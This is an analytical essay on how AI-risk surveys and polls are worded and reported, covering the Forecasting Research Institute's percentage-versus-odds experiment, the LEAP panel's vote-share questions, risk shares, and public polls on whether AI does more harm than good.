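The slogan shortens "at least 10%" to "10%", as newsrooms did with Hubinger's "more than 10%". It also leaves out the other half of the respondents. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, and the median was 5%, so "half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less" would have been just as faithful to the survey.

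The slogan fits the question about losing control of AI better. That question explicitly mentioned extinction or disempowerment, and its median answer in 2022 was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered it. In 2023, 51% of 661 people gave at least 10% on that question, while the share giving at least 10% to "extremely bad" in the split had dropped to 38%. So the 2023 results support either "half" or "just over a third", depending on the question.

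Even the journal article is slightly imprecise about the threshold. In one place Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. This can't be right for the question about control, where the median is 10%, because no more than half of the answers can be above the median. The 51% must include people who said exactly 10%, as the article's abstract implies.

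In the 2022 survey, 48% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outdo people at every task.

Reports of the 2023 wave used other numbers but left out some of the same details. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". That is the mean for the question with a deadline, which covered disempowerment as well as extinction and had a median of 5%. Both numbers came from the same survey, but a reader who saw both reports might think that researchers had become almost three times as worried.

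## Five percent or one in 15 million: how the answer format changes the estimate

AI Impacts asked researchers for their probabilities as percentages. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction both as a percentage and as odds. Their answers in odds were several hundred thousand times lower.

The experiment was a side study to the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022. For comparison, the institute asked some of the same questions of 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, recruited through the survey website Prolific. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

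In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate was one in 15 million.

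The 5% and the one in 15 million are both estimates of the chance of extinction from *any* cause. The institute also asked about extinction caused by AI, and those estimates fell by almost as much.

| Who answered, and how | Any cause, by 2100 | AI, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1-in-X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

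Since 5% is one in 20, the graduates' first estimate for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times their second (15 million ÷ 20). For AI the factor is 600,000 (30 million ÷ 50). In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a one in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

The follow-up drew on the same sample, so the lower estimates didn't come from surveying a less worried group of people. But it changed both the answer format and the examples, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

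### Typing a very small percentage

Few people type fractions of a percent, so someone who thinks extinction has a one in 15 million chance, but doesn't want to call it impossible, might well type 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. That would multiply their estimate by 150,000. It wouldn't explain the remaining factor of five, though, because at least half of the graduates answered 5% or more.

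Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, since little in daily life is that rare. His example is Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls it, a podcast host asked her for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

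People also overestimate small percentages when there is a right answer. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) discusses YouGov polling that asked people to guess the size of various groups. About 3% of American adults are gay or lesbian and about 3% are atheists, but the median guesses were 24% and 28%. These guesses are about population shares rather than credences, and they are only eight or nine times too high, whereas 5% is 750,000 times one in 15 million. Still, they make it plausible that part of the graduates' 5% reflects this general tendency rather than their beliefs about extinction.

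### Example odds as anchors

The graduates' median of one in 15 million is close to the one in 10 million given as the chance that a newborn becomes president. That figure may have acted as an anchor, a number seen before answering that pulls the answer towards it.

The institute looked into this by removing the lowest probabilities from its list of examples and asking again. Several respondents then picked whatever was lowest on the new list. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may want to say that they think the risk is very low. Either way, editing the examples changed these people's answers, so their numbers can't be taken literally.

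Examples can also inform people, and can raise estimates as well as lower them. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around one in 50,000. He added that nobody yet knows whether such hints improve estimates on average.

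Neither format would be neutral even without the examples. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are often between 5 and 95%, and they see "one in a million" used for lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" could answer 1% in one format and one in a million in the other, and feel they had given the same answer.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

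Some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea", and a survey that requires a numeric answer records this as 50%.

In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, unusually many people answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this in two studies to open-ended questions, which let people give any number. The excess of 50s disappeared when the researchers instead offered a scale with explicit answer options.

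Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People said they didn't know more often when they had answered 50% than when they had given other numbers. Those with less education or weaker number skills gave 50% as their answer more often because they more often didn't know. The "don't know" answers were also worse estimates, since they were less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

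Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question with two visual scales, a plain line and one with a magnifier. Both scales reduced the number of people answering 50%, and also 0% and 100%, especially among the less numerate. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, also found fewer 50s when the question was about a population instead of an individual. This change in wording is less useful for extinction, because there is only one humanity.

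Fifty-fifty answers can't account for the graduates' 5% on their own. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people have no idea and type 50%, and the other 80 all type 1%. The mean is 10.8%, but the median is still 1%. If the 80 gave a range of answers, the median would go up, but only from about the 40th lowest of their answers to about the 50th. The damage is much greater when a survey reports a mean. An analyst who can't ask again then has to guess what the people who typed 50% would otherwise have said, a problem that Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) take up in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*

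### A Harvard audience in the middle of the scale

Explicit options can also cause problems. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. The audience could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the results for the 89 people who filled it in both times.

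The main question added an instruction to AI Impacts' general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)".

Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, which the survey labelled "roughly a coin flip". Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answer, and none raised it.

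The results from before the talk look uncomfortably like guesswork. If everyone had picked one of the seven ranges at random, the expected mean would be

$$\frac{2.5+12.5+30+50+70+87.5+97.5}{7}=50\%$$

and the median would most likely be in the middle range. Four of the seven ranges start at 40% or higher, so about 57% of people would choose one of them. The actual share was 57%.

But people weren't picking at random. Two random picks would match one time in seven, or 14%, but 61% of the audience gave the same answer twice. They may have remembered their first answer, since only about an hour had passed, but the changes also went mostly in one direction. The resemblance does show that even people with no opinion could easily produce a mean of about 50% on this scale.

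The audience's answers were far above the AI researchers' 2023 median of 5%. Kestin and Soares think the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, the use of ranges, AI's progress between the two surveys, and the added instruction, which made the answer a conditional probability.

That condition could matter a lot. Suppose an audience member thinks AI is completely safe if governments step in, and gives a 50.5% chance of disaster if they don't. Their overall probability would match the researchers' mean of 16.2% if they put the chance of unimpeded development at 32% (16.2 ÷ 50.5). That estimate isn't absurd, so the two groups could disagree less about the danger than it seems.

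The effect of the ranges is harder to judge. Someone who puts the risk at one in 30 million has to choose "under 5%", which the analysis counts as 2.5%, or 750,000 times their estimate. This raises the mean but not the median, because dividing the bottom range more finely wouldn't change the middle respondent's answer. The ranges could still have raised the median, because five of the seven options are above 20%, which makes an answer of 5% look extreme. Nobody at the event answered the original question by filling in a blank, so there is no way to tell how much the ranges contributed.

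The rise of about six points is better evidence than the starting level, because the answer format was the same both times. However, Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel some pressure to give a high estimate.

### Worry, or a poor measuring tool

The 750,000-fold drop may mean that lay people's answers express worry rather than probability. On this view, "5%" means "this concerns me a bit", and "one in 15 million" means "this is about as unlikely as the rarest things on your list". Alternatively, people may have a rough idea of the probability, but percentages record it poorly when it is very low.

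Khan's 15% fits the first view, because she seems to have been describing her attitude. So do the respondents who chose the lowest example, whatever it was. But people also have trouble with small numbers when they have little reason to worry, as when they guess how many Americans are atheists. A poor tool would explain those cases too, so it is probably a large part of the explanation.

The risk share is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe divided by the probability of one from any cause. For extinction, the graduates' medians imply a risk share of 40% (2 ÷ 5) when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. Their estimates were far lower in odds, but AI's share of the total hardly changed. People may have a stable sense of how the dangers compare, even though they can't put it on a scale. Or both answers may just have ended up near the bottom of the list. Also,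 a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's ratio.

Even if the percentage format distorts people's estimates, that doesn't show that one in 15 million is their true opinion. A person who answers 2% in one survey and one in 30 million in the next probably had neither number in mind beforehand. Laypeople's percentages for extinction are still useful for comparing groups who answered the same question in the same format, but they shouldn't be used as probabilities in calculations.

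Karger asks whether people's opinions about what to do also depend on the format, which could help decide between the two views. If the graduates would support the same precautions after either survey, they were probably not basing that support on their numerical estimates. If their support fell sharply along with their estimates, it would be harder to dismiss the answers as mere expressions of worry.

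*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) uses the 750,000-fold difference to argue that a question's wording can badly bias a survey. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the criticized report, replied in a personal capacity that this confuses framing with the problem of measuring low probabilities. He attributes the drop to the measurement problem and says framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. Bouchard answered that the drop was still framing in the broad sense, like the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' results for "tasks" and "occupations".

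The disagreement is partly about a word, but Murphy's distinction can be tested. If the trouble is with low probabilities, the format should matter little for an event that people think has a 30% chance, because they can easily write "1 in 3". If any change of format shifts answers, it should matter there too. The gap between tasks and occupations can't settle this, because people gave the same kind of dates in both versions and only the description of the event changed. Until someone tests this, the 750,000-fold drop is a good reason to distrust a lay estimate of 2% but not one of 40%.

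### Whether experts have the same problem

The institute had not asked experts or superforecasters the one-in-X question when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. The effect may be smaller for them, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

They were also willing to type very small numbers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament with the institute, reports superforecaster medians as low as 0.0043%. The lowest nonzero forecast any participant gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in 100 billion. So the lack of whole numbers below 1% can't have been much of an obstacle for them, though they could still be sensitive to anchors.

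Even if the effect were smaller and the new format reduced superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, their 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would fall to about one in 260,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the educated public. This is a reason to trust them more on ordinary questions, but someone can be good at telling 20% from 40% without being able to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

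A decisive experiment would randomly assign experts, superforecasters and members of the public to answer either as a percentage or as "one in X", with or without examples. Some lists of examples would stop at one in 100, and others would go down to one in 10 million. If the experts' medians stayed within a factor of two or three across all versions, their 3% would deserve much more trust than the graduates' 2%. If the medians fell by a factor of thousands in some versions, the AI researchers' 5% would also be in doubt, because it came from the same kind of percentage question.

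The experiment would also need questions with known answers, like deaths from lightning, to show which format is more accurate, not just which gives lower numbers. In 2024 the institute was working on such a study, led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the difference would persist.

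Even so, the best format for lightning deaths might not be the best for human extinction. Karger suggests approaching extinction in steps, for example by asking how likely a random person is to be killed by lightning 50 years from now. Past records help less with that question than with this year's deaths, because technology may change the risk.

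## The expert panel whose vote shares were reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered a new set of questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first three rounds, with forecasts from 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, were 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. Giving them less weight to correct for this hardly changed the results.

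One question described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in months or less. When the institute released the paper on 10 November 2025, it announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

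But the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, and it plans to settle the question by polling the panel that December. The 23% is therefore a predicted vote share, not the chance that the scenario will happen.

### A vote share and a chance of winning

This difference is familiar from elections. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*, forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99% chance of winning, based on projections that she would get 56 to 60% of the electoral college vote. Reporting a projected 58% share of that vote as a 58% chance of winning would have misrepresented the forecast.

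Suppose a LEAP panelist thinks there are two ways the next few years could go. There is a 10% chance that AI advances so dramatically that 90% of the panel picks "rapid". There is a 90% chance that progress is more ordinary, in which case 15% of the panel picks "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is

$$0.10\times90\%+0.90\times15\%=9\%+13.5\%=22.5\%$$

"Rapid" wins the vote only in the first case, so its chance of winning is 10%. More than half of the 22.5% comes from the second case, in which progress isn't rapid but a minority says it is.

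This panelist should answer 22.5%, even though that share occurs in neither case. The institute scores forecasts of this kind by their squared error, and the mean has the lowest expected squared error. An answer of 22.5 has an expected squared error of about 506, compared with 563 for 15 and 663 for 10, which a panelist might enter after mistaking the question for one about the 10% chance.

More generally, if *q* is the chance that "rapid" wins, *a* is its average vote share when it wins and *b* is its average share when it loses, then

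$$\text{expected vote share}=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

A vote share of 23% is compatible with very different values of *q*. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" whatever happens gives it no chance of winning. Someone who expects "rapid" either to get no votes or to win a close three-way race with just over a third of the votes gives it a chance of almost 69%. The vote share and the chance of winning are equal if the panel would be unanimous either way, which seems unlikely for a panel that disagrees as much as this one.

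The chance of winning can also differ from the chance of rapid progress, because the panel could misjudge what has happened. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of reporting rapid progress if it has happened and a 20% chance if it hasn't. This person should give a verdict of "rapid" a probability of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

### The correction and the defence

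Bouchard, who had already criticised the scenarios, raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025. Another forum user, titotal, contacted the institute about it and later published a full analysis, which includes the 36% example. titotal points out that the paper gave three versions of the question. The main text gave the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose that scenario, and the appendix gave the actual question, which was about the percentage of panelists.

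The people who answered the survey could have mixed these up too, as its writers did, and they had to read several pages of scenarios along with the question. One superforecaster on the panel said he had mixed them up. The explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote suggest different readings of the question. One panelist wrote of a "roughly ~35% chance of AGI" by the end of 2030, which is a personal credence. Another predicted that opinion would stay divided regardless of AI's abilities, which is relevant to how a vote would split but not to what AI can do. The 23% is probably an average of answers to at least two questions, and there is no way to separate them now.

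By early December the institute had corrected both the paper and its announcement. They now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world best matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it can't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question. The corrected meaning also makes differences between groups harder to interpret. The public's average for "rapid" was 26%, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. Members of the public may expect faster progress than experts do, they may think experts are easily impressed, or more of them may have misread the question.

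The institute asked about a vote because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and without a vote there would be nothing to score the forecasts against. Karger added the example of Bob, who is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's opinion is worthless as evidence, but he may still predict his colleagues' answers well. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

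These are good reasons to ask about a vote, but they don't require asking what share each option will get. The institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes, and the 2030 poll would settle that just as well. It asked a similar question in spring 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the median expert gives an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The 80% is the probability that a majority will agree, not the share of panelists who will.

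Another option is to leave out the vote. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used much the same three scenarios but asked respondents for their own probability of each. The economists gave an average of 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. LEAP's average for slow progress was 28%, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the vote question, because the economists were a different group answering at a different time.

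### From fifty deaths to 800 million

In May and June 2026 LEAP asked about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these answers from the median expert:

| Answer | What it is a percentage for | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | The chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | None |
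| 2% | The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 |
| 10% | The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| 15% | The chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| 67% | AI's share of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) dies within five years. That is at least 16 million times the number of deaths needed for the 62% event. A single bad plane crash caused by AI would be enough for the 62% event, though the panelists most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

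An attack that killed nobody but did $100 billion in damage would also count. A threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion equates each death with $2 billion in damage, compared with $2.2 million in the institute's AIRO project. Both projects' thresholds are clear enough to forecast, but at most one can accurately reflect how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death.

The experts also gave a 50% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. Without that assumption, the chance is about 0.62 × 50%, or 31%, so the headline "50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035" would overstate it by more than half.

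The word "catastrophic" can refer to events of different sizes in different studies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress, and at 0.08% with slow progress. The two studies disagree much less than these figures suggest, because $100 billion in damage is enough to count as catastrophic in the MIT study.

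Combining the 10% and the 2% into an overall probability of an AI catastrophe requires the probability of rapid progress, which a vote share does not measure. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Someone who treats the announced 23% as the chance of rapid progress gets an overall probability of 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%. The panelist in the earlier example, who also predicted a vote share of about 23% but gave rapid progress only a 10% chance, would get 2.8%.

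The two numbers also don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. They apply to worlds where progress turns out to be rapid or slow, and those worlds may differ in other ways. If a war or a depression had held back AI, for example, the slow world would have dangers of its own. The comparison is still informative, because many panelists said faster progress itself raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

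Some of the panel's other risks don't involve mass death. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. This can't be added to the 10% to get a 35% chance of a bad future, because both could happen in the same future and the deadlines are 60 years apart. The experts also expect reported American cybercrime losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow ($70 billion against $46 billion), but that percentage compares two amounts and isn't a probability.

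### Two-thirds of the risk

The easiest number to misreport is the 67%. It is a risk share, a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\text{risk share}=\frac{P(\text{AI catastrophe}\mid\text{rapid progress})}{P(\text{any catastrophe}\mid\text{rapid progress})}=\frac{10\%}{15\%}\approx67\%$$

A 67% risk share means that if AI progress is rapid and a catastrophe then happens by 2100, there is a 67% chance that AI caused it. The median expert gives an 85% chance that no catastrophe happens. The risk share would also be 67% if the probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe and of any catastrophe were 0.02% and 0.03%, or 60% and 90%, so it doesn't show how large the danger is.

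AI's share of the total risk can rise as the world becomes safer. Suppose that better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons reduced the risk of a catastrophe not caused by AI from 5% to 1%, and that the risk from AI stayed at 10%. The total risk would fall from 15% to 11%, but AI's share would rise from 67% to 91%.

The institute calculated each respondent's ratio and then took the median. This is better than dividing one median by another, which can give a number that matches no respondent's ratio. For example, if three people put the AI risk at 1, 10 and 20%, and the total risk at 10, 50 and 21%, dividing the medians gives 10 ÷ 21, or 48%. Their individual ratios are 10%, 20% and 95%, so the median ratio is 20%. In LEAP's case both methods happen to give 67%.

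If AI progress is slow, AI's median share of the risk is about 30%. Together with the 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, this implies a total risk of about 7%, which leaves about 5% from other causes, the same as under rapid progress. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that the experts expect rapid progress to add risk from AI without much changing other risks.

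The risk share depends heavily on what counts as caused by AI. Panelists who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave low shares treated the other dangers as separate from AI. Two people could therefore assign the same probabilities to the same pandemics and wars and still report risk shares of 90% and 30%, because they disagree about whether disasters that people cause with AI's help count as caused by AI.

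### Weighing longer lives against a 10% chance

The next wave, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts for the same kinds of scenario:

| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
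| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| World average life satisfaction in 2040, from 0 to 10 | 5.44 | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

The experts also expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than double the recent rate. For emerging and developing economies, they expect close to 6%, not far above the 4.4% growth in 2025. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

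These forecasts are amounts, measured in deaths, years and growth rates, whereas the catastrophe forecasts are probabilities, so as they stand they don't add up to a two-way split of good and bad. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't leave 90% for longer lives, because a life expectancy of 95 years isn't a percentage share.

Deaths are the most promising common unit, because both waves include them. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe kills 800 million people, that is 64 million extra expected deaths. Rapid progress also prevents 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050, and if it prevented that many every year from then until 2100, the total would be about 57.5 million. Harm would then make up 64 ÷ (64 + 57.5), or about 53%, of the combined deaths caused and prevented.

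That 53% depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If the health benefit built up steadily between 2030 and 2050 instead of starting in 2050, it would prevent another 11.5 million deaths, and harm's share would drop to 48%. If the catastrophe were extinction, with eight billion deaths, harm's share would be about 90%. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe covers anything from killing 10% of humanity to killing all of it, and the forecasts don't show how the probability is spread across that range. The calculation also leaves out every other disease, and counts a child's death from malaria the same as a 90-year-old's death.

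Another problem is that the benefit forecasts are medians. If a person thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 90% chance of a long and healthy future, their median forecast describes some version of the healthy future, and it wouldn't change if the catastrophe were ten times as deadly. A single coherent view of the future can therefore produce both the 95 years and the 10%, but an expected harm share has to be calculated from means, which take the size of the catastrophe into account.

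Money works even less well as a common unit. The experts predicted that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These figures measure what AI is worth to its users, and a few heavy users push the average up. They exclude harm to other people, and extinction can't be priced the same way because nobody can name a payment they would accept for it.

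Life satisfaction covers health, wealth and everything else people care about, but the average includes only people who are alive to answer. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave it unchanged if the survivors were as satisfied as before, and ten more years of life at the same level of satisfaction wouldn't raise it. The forecasts also show almost no benefit on this measure, staying close to today's 5.44 however fast AI advances. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic hardly changed the average either.

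A survey can avoid choosing a unit by letting each respondent weigh the good against the bad. LEAP did this in spring 2026 when it asked for opinions on AI's overall impact on the United States. But the percentages from such a survey are shares of respondents.

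## Polls on whether AI does more harm than good

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for those opinions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Of those asked, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. These percentages are shares of respondents, not the chance that AI turns out well. An expert among the 57.5% can still give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance if progress is rapid, as the panel's median expert does. The other 42.5% of experts didn't necessarily expect harm, since some may have expected the good and the bad to balance.

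For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University interviewers phoned 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in "your day-to-day life". Of those polled, 55% said more harm, 34% said more good, and 11% gave no opinion.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February. Asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally positive and negative, while 13% were not sure.

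In Australia, 64% of adults said that AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, and 34% said the reverse, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The sample was 2,013 people, who answered between 2 and 15 March. Lyons-Jones (2026) describes the method in *Poll 2026*.

All of these numbers are respondent shares.

### Which side of the line

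Suppose 100 people each put the chance of net harm at 45%. A pollster makes them choose between "more good" and "more harm", and each picks the outcome they think more likely. All 100 pick "more good", so the share of pessimists in the poll is 0%. If a bad year for AI then raises everyone's estimate by ten points, to 55%, all 100 pick "more harm" and the share of pessimists rises to 100%.

The share can also stay the same while beliefs change a great deal. If 55 of the 100 people raise their estimates from 51% to 99%, and the other 45 stay at 10%, the share of pessimists is 55% both times, but the average estimate rises from about 33% to 59%.

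Quinnipiac's result therefore puts only loose limits on Americans' average credence that AI will do them more harm than good. At the lowest, the 55% are barely above 50% and everyone else is at zero, which makes the average 27.5%. At the highest, the 55% are certain of harm, the 34% are barely below 50%, and the 11% who gave no opinion are privately certain of harm too:

$$0.55\times100\%+0.34\times50\%+0.11\times100\%=83\%$$

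Any average between about 28% and 83% fits the poll.

Graded answers give some idea of how far people's expectations are from an even balance of benefit and harm. Pew's 40% includes 20% who expected a somewhat negative impact and 20% who expected a very negative one, while only 4% expected a very positive one. But the grades don't separate how large an impact people expect from how sure they are of it. Someone might answer "very negative" because they are sure of serious harm, or because they think a disaster is only possible but can't stop thinking about it.

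### Adding a middle answer

Pew also asked about AI's impact on "you, personally", which is close to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. Quinnipiac offered two answers, while Pew's fall into four groups once the "very" and "somewhat" answers are combined. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered three answers. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), reported only good and bad.

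| Effect on | Poll (2026) | Harm or negative | Good or positive | Equal | Unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents themselves | Quinnipiac University, March | 55% | 34% | Not offered | 11% |
| Respondents themselves | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |
| Society | ABC News, October | 57% | 42% | None reported | None reported |
| Society | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
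| Society | Gallup | 39% | 9% | 52% | None reported |

In both pairs, a majority expects or sees harm only when the question offers no middle answer. With Gallup's figures, a headline writer could truthfully report either that most Americans don't think AI does more harm than good, or that those who do outnumber those who think it does more good than harm by more than four to one.

The table doesn't provide a rule for converting one kind of poll into the other. On personal effects, Pew's negative share is 24 points below Quinnipiac's, while its positive share is only 11 points below. On society, Pew's negative share is 17 points below the ABC poll's, and its positive share is 26 points below. So the people in the middle seem to lean towards harm in the first comparison and towards good in the second. Part of this difference may come from the wording or the eight months between the polls on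 society. Only an experiment that gave random halves of one sample different answer options could isolate the effect of the middle answer.

"Equal" is also hard to interpret. A person could choose it because they expect large benefits and large harms, such as cured cancers and mass unemployment, or because they expect small ones, such as slightly better spellcheckers and slightly more spam. Some people probably choose it because they have no view and don't want to admit it.

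### What respondents may be weighing

Gallup asked whether AI *does* more harm than good, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *will*. The ABC poll, which also asked about the present, found that 50% of Americans think AI is good for them personally and 49% think it is bad, while Quinnipiac found a clear majority expecting harm. The difference in tense might explain this gap, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot today and still expect to lose their job to one in five years.

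People also give different answers for themselves and for society. In Pew's survey, negative answers exceeded positive ones by 24 points when respondents were asked about society, but by only 8 points when they were asked about themselves. The ABC poll has a similar gap. According to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026), men were slightly more likely to expect a positive effect on themselves (29%) than a negative one (27%).

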